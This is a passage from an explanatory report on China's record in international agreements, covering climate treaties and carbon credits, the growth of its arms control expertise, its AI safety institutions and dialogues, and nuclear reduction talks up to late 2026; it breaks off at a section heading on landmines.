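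The annexes list countries by name and include no formula for sorting them, so a country does not move between them as it grows richer or emits more. China became the world's largest emitter around 2007 but kept the same legal position as the poorest countries.

### Kyoto: no cap, and credits to sell

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required the Annex I countries together to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2012. China had no cap. By Chmutina's account, it had proposed that developed countries cut by 35 percent by 2020. In Buenos Aires in 1998, it rejected even voluntary commitments for developing countries. The US Senate had already resolved unanimously not to accept a treaty that left developing countries without commitments, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

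Kyoto also let China sell emission credits. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, a company in an Annex I country could pay for a project that cut emissions in a developing country and count the cut as its own. Each tonne of carbon dioxide cut, or the equivalent in another gas, earned one credit. China at first distrusted such schemes as a way for rich countries to avoid cutting emissions at home. It became keener when it saw that they could fund energy efficiency and reduce local pollution. In 2010 Chmutina counted 2,023 Chinese projects out of 4,869 worldwide, and China eventually earned more than half of all credits issued.

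The scheme worked only if the cuts would not have happened anyway. Otherwise the buyer emitted an extra tonne with no additional cut to offset it. Critics worried about this in many projects, but the largest dispute was over HFC-23, the waste gas from refrigerant factories.

Under Kyoto's rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, put the cost of destroying the gas at €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, against an average credit price of €12. A factory could therefore spend about €2,000 on burning a tonne of HFC-23 and sell the credits for about €140,000. According to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?*, 19 HFC-23 projects, most of them in China, accounted for half of all credits.

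Campaigners argued that factories had a reason to make more refrigerant just to produce more waste gas. In November 2010 the UN board that ran the scheme decided to revise its rules, and the European Commission proposed banning the credits from Europe's carbon market from 2013. The Chinese government took 65 percent of the revenue from HFC-23 credits, and a government fund that collected a share of the income had a stake in keeping the trade going. Xie Fei, an official at the fund, warned that without the trade, factories would "stop incinerating the gases". The Environmental Investigation Agency called this blackmail. Xie replied that the media had quoted him out of context, Dialogue Earth reported. In 2011 the UN board cut the number of credits by two thirds, and the European ban went ahead.

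Like the Multilateral Fund, the credits paid China for cutting emissions, but China did not have to accept any limit in return. This gave China a good reason to defend Kyoto when other governments wanted to replace it.

### Copenhagen: the dispute over targets

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first set of targets, which ended in 2012. China wanted to keep Kyoto for the developed countries and negotiate separately about everyone else. The European Union had begun to favour merging the two sets of talks, which could have exposed China to binding limits.

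On 26 November, eleven days before the conference opened, China announced its first international climate target. It would cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, by 40 to 45 percent from the 2005 level by 2020. Emissions can still rise under such a target if the economy grows fast enough. For example, if output triples while intensity falls by 45 percent, emissions rise by 65 percent. Premier Wen Jiabao told the summit, in *Build Consensus and Strengthen Cooperation* (2009), that the target would take "tremendous efforts". But he said in the same speech that China's carbon intensity had fallen by 46 percent between 1990 and 2005, so the target was a slightly smaller cut than China had achieved in the previous 15 years.

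Wen called the target "a voluntary action" and said China had not tied it to any other country's target. He said it would be supervised through Chinese law and public opinion.

The United States would not accept this. E Magazine's *Chasing after China* reports that the chief US negotiator, Todd Stern, said his country would sign nothing without strict checks on China's cuts. The United States itself offered a modest cut of 17 percent below 2005 levels by 2020, which is only about 4 percent below 1990 levels, according to the Chinese journalist Cao in *When China said "no"*.

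In the last hours of the conference, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short text, the *Copenhagen Accord* (2009). Developing countries would check their own actions and report the results every two years. Other governments could discuss the reports through "international consultations and analysis", under rules that respected national sovereignty. Outsiders would verify only foreign-funded actions. Developed countries set a goal of raising $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. Several governments objected to how the five had made the deal, so the conference took note of the accord instead of adopting it.

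### Who was to blame?

The best-known Western account blames China. Mark Lynas, a British writer attached to the Maldives delegation, sat in on the leaders' closed meeting on 18 December. In a Guardian article reprinted by the Taipei Times (2009), he wrote that China "wrecked the talks". He saw the Chinese delegate remove a goal of halving world emissions by 2050, a 2020 date for their peak, and the developed countries' promise to cut their own emissions by 80 percent. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, furiously asked why those countries could not even mention their own targets.

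China had a practical reason to object. Cao cites a Chinese delegate, Lü Xuedu, who calculated that halving emissions from the 1990 level would leave the whole world 10.5 billion tonnes a year. China had emitted 6 billion in 2005 and, at its current growth, might need all 10.5 billion. This probably also answers Merkel's question, because a treaty that fixed both the world total and the developed countries' share would, by subtraction, set a limit for developing countries.

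The Chinese government gave a very different account. Beijing Review (2010), a state magazine, described Wen shuttling between leaders and rescuing the talks from collapse. Western officials had complained that he snubbed the other leaders by sending a vice foreign minister, He Yafei, to a key meeting. Third World Network reports that Wen said in March 2010 that nobody had told him China was invited, and that he never received an explanation. *China defends role at Copenhagen* (2009) reports that He Yafei told those present that "any scheme in darkness would probably lead to a fruitless summit".

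The missing invitation was for the night of 17 December, so it does not explain why Wen also stayed away from the session Lynas watched the next day. But Lynas was not a neutral witness either, since the Maldives had clashed with China over a stricter temperature goal. Prospect's *Final Copenhagen wrap-up* (2009) disputes his claim that China came to wreck the summit. It reports that China's lead negotiator could not get into the building for three days, and quotes a lawyer at the talks who thought the Chinese "simply didn't want to let go of Kyoto".

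China seems to have removed the numerical targets, but a binding treaty was unlikely anyway, because the US Senate had not passed a climate law and, as Cao points out, India did not want an emissions cap either.

### What changed by 2015

In 2011 governments decided to negotiate a new agreement that would apply to every country, but China kept defending the old division between developed and developing countries. In a 2013 submission quoted in Eckersley's *Rethinking leadership*, it called this division "the very foundation of the Convention regime" and warned that changing the annexes would lead nowhere.

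China's domestic circumstances changed faster than its diplomacy. By 2013, smog in Beijing and other cities had become a political problem. Much of it came from burning coal, so measures to clean the air also reduced carbon dioxide emissions. China had built large solar and wind industries that needed customers. Economic growth was slowing, and the government wanted to rely less on heavy industry. China Policy's *Paris* attributes China's helpfulness in 2015 mainly to these domestic changes. Eckersley largely agrees, and adds that an international agreement would help the central government push through economic reforms.

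These motives did not extend to emissions elsewhere. Between 2007 and 2014, 66 percent of Chinese finance for power generation abroad went to coal.

In November 2014, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced their countries' climate targets in Beijing. China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and the United States promised to cut its emissions 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. The United States had proposed the joint announcement, which took more than a year to prepare. It let Obama tell Congress that China was acting too, and it gave China prestige. The text said that countries' responsibilities should be seen "in light of different national circumstances". This wording, which later went into the Paris Agreement, let the two governments keep the principle that countries have different responsibilities without using the old lists to assign them. But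 a few weeks later, at talks in Lima, Chinese negotiators were again defending a strict division between developed and developing countries.

### The Paris design

The Paris Agreement requires every party to submit a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Each plan should go further than the last. Each government decides what goes into its plan and has no legal duty to achieve the target it sets.

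The legal duties mostly concern openness. All parties must report their emissions and progress every two years under common rules, and international experts review the reports. Developing countries that lack the capacity can report in less detail. In its 2015 submission, China had said that any review of developing countries should be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respecting national sovereignty". The final compromise applied these limits to the review of every country.

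China and the United States joined the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016, just before China hosted the G20 summit in Hangzhou. This brought the total to 26 countries with 39 percent of world emissions, according to adelphi's *Bonn climate negotiations*. The agreement needed 55 countries with 55 percent of emissions to take effect, and it reached both thresholds within weeks.

### Did China change, or did the treaty?

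The Paris Agreement moved toward China's position on whether targets should be binding. Falkner (2016) describes it as a break with more than 20 years of UN negotiations, in which governments had tried to agree on mandatory cuts. In 2009 Wen had described China's target as voluntary and chosen to suit its national circumstances, and the 2015 agreement took roughly this approach for all countries. China and its allies also blocked a proposal, backed by the EU, African countries and small island states, for an outside review of each target before it became final.

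China and the United States both helped bring about the move to self-set targets. Eckersley traces these targets to papers that the United States submitted in 2013, when it knew the Senate would not ratify binding ones. The European Union had to give up its demand for legally binding commitments because neither China nor the United States, the two largest emitters, would accept them. If the United States had been willing to accept a binding cap, China would have found its own refusal much harder to defend.

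China changed its position on which countries have to act. The annexes it had called the foundation of the system do not appear in the Paris Agreement. China must submit targets and reports as developed countries do, and it has accepted that its total emissions will have to fall. These were real concessions, but China's slowing growth and its clean-energy industry had made them much easier to accept than they would have been in 2009.

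### China's targets and its emissions

| Date | China's main targets |
|---|---|
| November 2009 | By 2020: carbon intensity 40–45 percent below 2005; about 15 percent of energy from non-fossil sources |
| June 2015 | Carbon dioxide to peak around 2030; by 2030, carbon intensity 60–65 percent below 2005 and about 20 percent non-fossil energy |
| October 2021 | Carbon dioxide to peak before 2030, with net zero before 2060; by 2030, carbon intensity over 65 percent below 2005, about 25 percent non-fossil energy and over 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar |
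| September 2025 | By 2035: all greenhouse gases 7–10 percent below their peak; over 30 percent non-fossil energy; 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar |

Xi announced the 2035 targets by video to a UN summit, and China formally submitted them on 3 November 2025, according to the UNFCCC's record. They included China's first absolute target, one to cut total emissions instead of emissions per unit of output (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2025). This target was also China's first to cover all greenhouse gases.

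China has not said when its emissions will peak or at what level. The limit will be looser if emissions are higher beforehand, as with the baselines for CFCs and HFCs. Experts had told Carbon Brief that a fair contribution to keeping warming to 1.5°C would be a cut of at least 30 percent from 2023 levels. *China's 2025 NDC* (2025), by the climate think tank E3G, says the target falls short of China's economic potential.

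China tends to set targets it expects to beat. It reported that its carbon intensity in 2020 was 48.4 percent below the 2005 level, a larger cut than it had promised. It also passed its 2030 goal for wind and solar capacity in 2024, and had over 2,000 gigawatts by October 2026. To meet its 2035 target of 3,600 gigawatts, it needs to add less than 180 gigawatts a year, about half of what it added in 2024.

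China's carbon dioxide emissions may already have peaked. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, estimates that they have been flat or falling since March 2024. They rose by 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026 but fell by 3.1 percent in the third, and were 0.5 percent lower for the year to date. In the third quarter, solar, wind and nuclear generation grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand, and electric vehicles reached 67 percent of car sales in September.

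Some of the fall may be temporary, because the war in Iran disrupted oil supplies. China is also still building coal power stations at a near-record rate. The Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific estimate, gives slightly less favourable figures for recent years. It shows slow growth in 2024 and 2025 and projects a fall of 0.9 percent for 2026, according to China Daily's *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (2026). China produces 32 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, so even a small percentage change in its emissions matters.

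### Paying without an obligation

China has held on to the old division between developed and developing countries most firmly over money. Under Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, developed countries "shall" provide finance to developing ones, while other countries may do so voluntarily. China pressed for the word "shall" and considers its own contributions voluntary.

In September 2015 China promised ¥20 billion, about $3.1 billion, for a climate fund to help other developing countries, slightly more than the $3 billion the United States had pledged to the UN's Green Climate Fund. In 2024 China said it had provided and mobilised over ¥177 billion since 2016. Because China pays through its own channels, it chooses the projects and the terms, and no treaty body can tell it that it has paid too little.

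In Baku in 2024, governments set a goal of raising $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. Developed countries wanted China to share the duty, but its contributions remained voluntary. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that before the 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey, Li Gao, the head of China's delegation, called for a roadmap for developed countries to deliver the money.

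China also objects to trade pressure. The climate treaties have no trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's, but the European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement. At Antalya, China joined Brazil, South Africa and India in opposing such charges as protectionist.

### After the American withdrawals

President Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. It left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 under President Joe Biden, and left again in January 2026. China stayed both times, although it could have used either departure as an excuse to do less.

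China did not take over the American role. In *Clear waters and green mountains* (2017), Geall thought China was unlikely to lead, and Eckersley finds that it remained defensive in the talks on the Paris Agreement's detailed rules. At the 2018 summit in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to welcome a scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, and China did not speak up for that goal. During the second American withdrawal, China submitted a new type of target for 2035, but set it cautiously.

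The Antalya summit ended on 22 November 2026 without its main agreement. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text because it did not mention fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), while many developing countries complained about the lack of money. China had said at the opening that a show of solidarity was "more important than specific problems". Afterwards Li said that China was deeply disappointed and warned against mutual blame, according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026). Western governments, which had accused China of emptying the Copenhagen agreement of content, refused a weak text in Antalya that China was apparently ready to accept.

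## How China built the expertise to negotiate

When China took its seat at the Geneva disarmament conference in 1980, its Foreign Ministry had no office devoted to arms control. By the end of 1997 it had a department of about 40 people, and the armed forces, the weapons laboratories and a few universities had research groups on the subject. Over the same years China moved from treaties that hardly affected it to a verified limit on its own nuclear weapons. This order of events only partly supports the claim that a government needs its own specialists before it can accept detailed limits.

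### From five officials to a department

*Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) recounts that the Foreign Ministry set up a disarmament division in 1982, staffed by five officials with general knowledge of international organisations. The ministry posted small teams to Geneva and New York, and in 1983 it created the post of special ambassador for disarmament. The first ambassador, Qian Jiadong, had no experience of arms control, but he had been a secretary to Premier Zhou Enlai and the leadership trusted him.

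Chinese officials learned to negotiate by serving in the Geneva delegation. Military intelligence began sending officers there in about 1982, and more than 20 had served by the early 2000s. The defence industry's information centre also sent staff, who helped the diplomats answer technical proposals. Chinese ministries rarely dealt with one another at this level, so a posting to Geneva was often an official's first chance to work with colleagues from China's army or weapons industry.

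President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, alarmed China and drew more people into arms control work. In October 1986 about 50 specialists met at the seaside resort of Beidaihe for China's first large conference on arms control. No nuclear weapons or aerospace scientists gave papers.

Those scientists took up the subject over the next few years. The China Academy of Engineering Physics in Sichuan, which runs most of the nuclear weapons programme, worked on technical problems and built verification equipment. Scientists at its Beijing branch, the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, which designs warheads, studied questions such as what a test ban should cover. At the aerospace ministry, a group of five researched missile defence and missile exports. They spent ten days a year discussing one another's papers and advised the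 Foreign Ministry unpaid.

In the early 1990s the defence industry brought 10 to 20 leading experts together every month or two. The test ban talks then required the Foreign Ministry, the laboratories and the military to consult regularly for more than two years. The secretive force that operates China's nuclear missiles took part for the first time.

By 1997 the ministry's 15 arms control diplomats could not keep up with the work, and that autumn their division became a full department, although the ministry was shrinking. The change also gave its head, Sha Zukang, a higher rank when he argued with other parts of the government. Gill and Medeiros describe the new department's four divisions. One dealt with nuclear testing, materials and exports, another with chemical and biological weapons, and a third with missiles and conventional arms. The fourth did research for the other three.

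### Foreign scientists and foundations

Americans outside government provided much of the early training. Stanford University began inviting Chinese officers and defence researchers for a year at a time in the early 1980s, and several went home and started China's first arms control research programmes. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, had taught almost 50 young Chinese people at its summer schools by 2001. From 1999, a centre in Monterey, California, taught four members of the Foreign Ministry's new department each year, and some soon became division directors.

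In April 1988 the warhead designers' institute helped to organise an arms control seminar in Beijing with the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts (ISODARCO), which is based in Italy. ISODARCO (1988) recorded eight Western participants and about 50 Chinese. According to Medeiros, a grant from the MacArthur Foundation in Chicago helped pay for the seminar. By 2000 the seminar, held every two years, drew 50 foreigners.

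The most senior contacts began the following month. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, was advising China on a particle accelerator. He also chaired the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, and he used a trip there to meet about 30 Chinese scientists, many of them weapons designers. Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, reconstructs the meeting from Panofsky's diary. Zhu Guangya, the technical head of China's nuclear weapons programme, did not attend. But a mutual friend, the Nobel laureate T. D. Lee, arranged a lunch where Zhu promised to do his best to set up a Chinese counterpart to Panofsky's committee.

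Zhu needed permission from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body. At the first formal talks, that October, the Chinese scientists reported to him every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to give. The Chinese scientists were therefore hardly independent, but this helped the Americans, who were in effect talking to the people who ran the programme. Zhu formally established the Chinese group in 1991.

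### What the specialists could do

Specialists could tell the government which limits would matter. At the October 1988 talks, Hu Side, a leading weapons scientist, dismissed the idea of banning only tests above 10 kilotons. The first stage of a modern weapon, which sets off the rest, is the difficult part to develop, and its yield is usually below 10 kilotons. A country could therefore obey such a ban and keep improving its warheads. A diplomat without technical advice might have taken the proposal for a serious restriction or an easy concession.

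China's experts could also judge what inspectors would be able to see. From 1995, American and Chinese weapons laboratories held workshops on verification technology and accounting for nuclear material. The Nautilus Institute's list of papers from a later Beijing seminar includes one on joint exercises in which the two sides simulated test ban inspections. This kind of knowledge bears directly on the inspection terms China fought over in the test ban talks.

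Expertise gave the Foreign Ministry a better chance in disputes with the military. In the 1980s the ministry had often lacked both knowledge and information. According to an account cited by Gill and Medeiros, its American department had a draft of the new missile export guidelines but did not know that another part of the ministry was negotiating a missile sale to Saudi Arabia that contradicted them. By the mid-1990s Sha and his colleagues could answer the generals' technical objections to a test ban.

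It is harder to establish how much the foreigners changed Chinese minds. Medeiros reports that the American physicist Richard Garwin's warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons apparently helped persuade the warhead designers' institute to support joining the NPT. Garwin counted China's signing of the test ban among the achievements of the scientists' talks. Panofsky believed the talks had helped end China's attachment to "peaceful" nuclear explosions before it joined the NPT in 1992. Both men were judging their own work, and Panofsky's claim fits the record badly, since China demanded an exemption for such explosions until June 1996. One Chinese physicist who turned against such explosions told Wang he had done so because of the pollution they would cause, not because of Panofsky.

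### Knowledge used to resist

The same knowledge helped China to avoid limits or soften their effect. In 1986 Zhu and his colleagues, expecting the United States to propose a complete test ban eventually, persuaded the government to speed up underground testing. They did so again in 1992. According to Wang, the tests were meant to perfect the neutron bomb and smaller warheads before a ban. The talks with Panofsky came two years after the 1986 decision, so they cannot have prompted it, but they gave the scientists a better view of what the Americans were planning.

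American sanctions also led China's missile industry to develop arms control expertise. After the United States penalised Chinese missile companies in 1991, the academy that built surface-to-surface missiles started its own arms control group, whose experts advised the Foreign Ministry. In the same year, a network of aerospace exporters began studying the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, largely to find out how much they could still sell.

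Missile defence is the clearest case. American scientists who opposed their own government's plans explained to Chinese colleagues how advanced defences could undermine the 1972 treaty restricting such systems. The Chinese scientists then pressed their Foreign Ministry to take up the issue. From 1999 China campaigned against the American programme in newspapers, on television and at the United Nations. At the disarmament conference in Geneva, it tied talks on ending production of material for nuclear bombs to talks on weapons in space. The United States refused to negotiate on space weapons, and the conference came to a halt. Despite the campaign, the United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the treaty. Medeiros concludes that China's specialists had become "more sophisticated interlocutors and adversaries".

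Gallagher adds that China studies advanced military technologies for reasons that have little to do with accepting limits. It does so partly to avoid being surprised by the technologies, and partly to be included when governments discuss how to use them.

### Which came first?

| Date | What China did | Specialists it had |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Joined the IAEA and the biological weapons ban | A new, very small ministry division and a few military and industry researchers |
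| 1992 | Joined the NPT | The same bodies, larger, plus research groups a few years old in the weapons laboratories |
| September 1996 | Signed the test ban | About 15 diplomats, with regular advice from the laboratories and the military |
| April 1997 | Ratified the chemical weapons ban | Much the same |
| Autumn 1997 | – | A ministry department of about 40 |

China did not need many specialists to join the agreements of 1984, which required little of it. It also accepted the two treaties with serious inspections without waiting for the new department. Medeiros finds that the community grew mainly in reaction to events, as each new negotiation created demand for people who understood it. Even the weapons scientists' interest followed a political decision. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping overruled the managers of the weapons programme and ended atmospheric nuclear tests, and Zhu and his colleagues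 saw that diplomacy could suddenly change their work.

Joining a negotiation is a smaller step than accepting its result. By the time China signed the test ban, its diplomats had spent 16 years in Geneva and its weapons scientists had studied arms control for most of a decade. That gave them time to learn which terms China could accept. Similarly, China's ministries worked out their conditions before joining the ozone agreement, and the environment agency built effective local enforcement years later.

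China therefore seems to have needed expertise to negotiate detailed limits and carry them out, but not to decide to take part. The main evidence is the test ban, a single case that is not enough to establish a general rule. The leadership overruled the weapons scientists in that case, showing how little specialists could decide on their own. Johnston gives more weight to contact, arguing that growing social interaction in international security bodies led Chinese officials to accept tighter commitments. The timing does not show whether contact or expertise mattered more, because both grew alongside China's commitments in the 1990s.

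Later events suggest that expertise is not enough to bring about negotiations. An agency of the US Defense Department spent about $5 million over 15 years on unofficial nuclear talks between American and Chinese experts. It stopped funding them in 2019, according to CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, as Chinese participation declined and China still would not agree to official talks. By then China had far more specialists than in 1996, but its leaders did not want to negotiate.

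### The AI specialists

China's AI safety community also began with a few people and a lot of foreign contact. China's closest equivalent to a national AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. By then, Britain, the United States and several other countries had set up government institutes to test advanced models. The Chinese association has official backing, but it is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no regulatory powers. It resembles the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, founded in 2001, which China presented as its first non-governmental body in that field although it was subordinate to the Foreign Ministry.

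Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest technical position. It is a state-backed institute that trains large models, so its researchers can study their inner workings directly. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that advises on AI safety and explains Chinese work to foreigners. The framework sets "red lines" for intolerable dangers and "yellow lines" as early warnings, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The laboratory tested the leading models of the time and found that none crossed a red line, but models have improved so much since then that this result is not a useful guide to current ones.

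Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance has closer ties to policymaking. Its dean, Xue Lan, has also chaired a government committee of experts on AI governance, and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying has been a prominent figure at the institute. Neither the institute nor Concordia AI can impose rules on companies. The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, has more practical influence because companies use its requirements to check generative AI services before registering them with the regulator. The committee published a framework for AI safety governance in September 2024 and revised it a year later.

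Scientists' dialogues have also resumed, this time about AI. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese computer scientists such as Andrew Yao and Western ones such as Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. They publish their joint statements, which puts some public pressure on governments but probably makes it harder to discuss secrets. Panofsky's group had promised not to issue any, so that weapons scientists could speak frankly.

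### Compared with the mid-1990s

Ordinary research contacts are much wider in AI than they ever were in nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. It remained so through 2022, the last year with complete figures, although most American papers had no foreign co-author. A Chinese negotiator on AI would therefore have many more people to consult than Qian Jiadong had in 1983.

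These people are further from the technology a treaty would limit than Zhu Guangya's group was. His group included the designers of China's bombs, and all of them worked for the state. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build many of China's best AI models, and the professors who attend international dialogues do not control those companies. The arms control specialists of 1996 had also spent two years defending a treaty text clause by clause, against foreign governments and their own military. Writing a voluntary framework helps prepare people for that work, but it does not force ministries and companies to settle their differences.

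The worry that shared knowledge will help a rival also applies to AI. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety methods also make models more capable, and that tests for dangerous biological or nuclear knowledge can expose national secrets. They consider research on verification, or ways to check that others are keeping an agreement, one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. American and Chinese weapons scientists had also worked on verification, and by the late 1990s they were practising inspections together. That laboratory programme ended in 1999 amid American accusations of Chinese spying.

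## Agreements China has refused

China has had specialists who could negotiate nuclear reductions since the 1990s, but it has never agreed to start negotiations. It has also stayed out of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, and out of two voluntary arrangements against the spread of missiles and other weapons. In 2016 it rejected a ruling under the Law of the Sea Convention, a treaty it had ratified.

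### Nuclear reductions: a condition that moved

China says it will join nuclear reduction talks once the United States and Russia have cut their much larger arsenals, but it has changed how far it says they must cut.

| Date | What had to happen first |
|---|---|
| 1982 | The superpowers halve their arsenals and stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons |
| 1988 | "Drastic" or "substantial" cuts, with no figure |
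| July 2020 | The United States comes down to China's level |
| November 2025 | More "drastic and substantive" cuts, verifiable and legally binding, until conditions are "ripe" |

According to Gallagher, China promised in 1982 to stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons if the superpowers did the same and halved their arsenals. The superpowers had over 50,000 warheads between them at the time. The United States and Russia now have about 10,500, so they have long since made the cuts China asked for. They have not stopped improving their weapons, so China can say that they never met the whole condition. But by 1988 China was no longer asking for half. The timing is suspicious, because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed in principle in October 1986 to halve their long-range forces.

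In 2020, after the Trump administration invited China to join its nuclear arms talks with Russia, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said China would take part "the next day" if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. He added that he knew it would not.

China's main argument is that its small force might not survive an American first strike. Meier and Staack write that China worries about missile defences, intermediate-range missiles in Asia and advanced conventional arms. A small force also depends more on secrecy, because an enemy that knew where every missile was could try to destroy them all. Fu has said that in these circumstances nobody can expect China to be "both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers".

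But China also resists limits where it is ahead. Meier and Staack think China is unlikely to discuss hypersonic weapons, which are fast, manoeuvring missiles in which it leads the United States. China refused to join the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Harry Harris, estimated that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have broken that treaty.

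### The arsenal's growth

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and now has about 620, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. Since 2020 it has built some 320 missile silos in three desert fields, and the US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the present total at roughly 600, with more in production. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), gives these estimates for January 2026:

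| Country | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile, including deployed | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |

China has loaded hundreds of missiles into the desert silos and is finishing 30 more silos in its eastern mountains, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. China could end up with at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia, though far fewer warheads.

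Some American officials think China wants to match the United States, or to be able to threaten its neighbours. Zhang, who relies largely on Chinese-language sources, argues that China is still following its old strategy against a new main enemy. China built its 1980s force to hit Soviet cities, and few of those missiles could reach the United States. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main threat, and they set the size of the new force during military reforms in 2015–16. On this account, further growth will depend heavily on what missile defences and precision weapons the United States builds.

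The new silos are consistent with both explanations, because a country might want more missiles either to have some left after a first strike or to achieve equality. Gallagher wrote in 2019 that China had "not (yet)" begun a major build-up because its experts were still confident that it could retaliate. The build-up started soon afterwards, which suggests that the experts had lost that confidence or that China's leaders wanted more than the ability to retaliate.

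The gap in numbers also makes a three-way treaty hard to design. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The same limit would let China deploy 45 times as many as it does now. A freeze would hold China to about an eighth of either rival's total. A cut to China's level would require the United States and Russia to give up roughly seven eighths of their warheads.

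### After New START

New START expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits, but President Trump turned him down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Trump called for three-way negotiations with Russia and China (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026)). China declined in October. Its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said it would be unfair to expect the same commitments from China as from countries with far larger arsenals, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az in *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном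 разоружении* (2026).

A month later Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. On 19 November they issued a declaration that commits the three countries to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" but mentions no limits (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

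There are two hints that China's position may be softening. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. Trump also told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If his account is accurate, this would be China's first numerical condition since the early 1980s, apart from Fu's demand for equality, and it would still leave the United States with about five times as many warheads as China. But this is only Trump's account of a private exchange, and Mao had repeated the old argument weeks before.

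Earlier talks give little reason for optimism. The five nuclear-weapon states have been talking since 2010 without a tangible result on disarmament. They met again in New York in October 2026, the same week CNN reported a Chinese proposal for visits to each other's weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

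For China, the Shenzhen declaration resembles the agreements it joined in the 1980s. China appeared in the declaration as an equal of the two largest nuclear powers and accepted no limit on its own forces.

### What China offers instead

China's main counter-proposal is a no-first-use treaty, which it put to the 2026 NPT conference. It had sent a draft to the other four nuclear-weapon states in January 1994. According to China's State Council Information Office, it raised the idea again in July 2024. Only Russia has exchanged a no-first-use promise with China, in 1994. China and the United States agreed in 1998 to stop aiming their nuclear weapons at each other.

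The United States has long dismissed no-first-use promises as propaganda. Nobody can verify one, and the Soviet Union made one in 1982 without changing its war plans. The United States also protects its allies partly by threatening to use nuclear weapons first. China has no allies to protect this way, and its 620 warheads could not disarm either rival in a first strike. China would therefore give up less than the United States under the no-first-use treaty, but more under warhead limits now.

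China's proposal on space weapons has a similar slant. China and Russia submitted a draft treaty in 2008 and a revised version in 2014 that would ban weapons in orbit, where China fears American missile defences. The draft would not ban developing ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, a type China had tested in 2007.

China supports a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear bombs, but insists on negotiating it in the Geneva disarmament conference. The conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked the talks for years. Meier and Staack report suspicions that China encourages Pakistan. The other four nuclear-weapon states have announced that they have stopped producing such material, but China has made no such announcement.

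*China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* (Mokry, 2026) finds that China's latest policy paper proposes norms for newer fields such as military AI but no ceilings or verification for its nuclear forces.

### Landmines, cluster munitions and the nuclear ban

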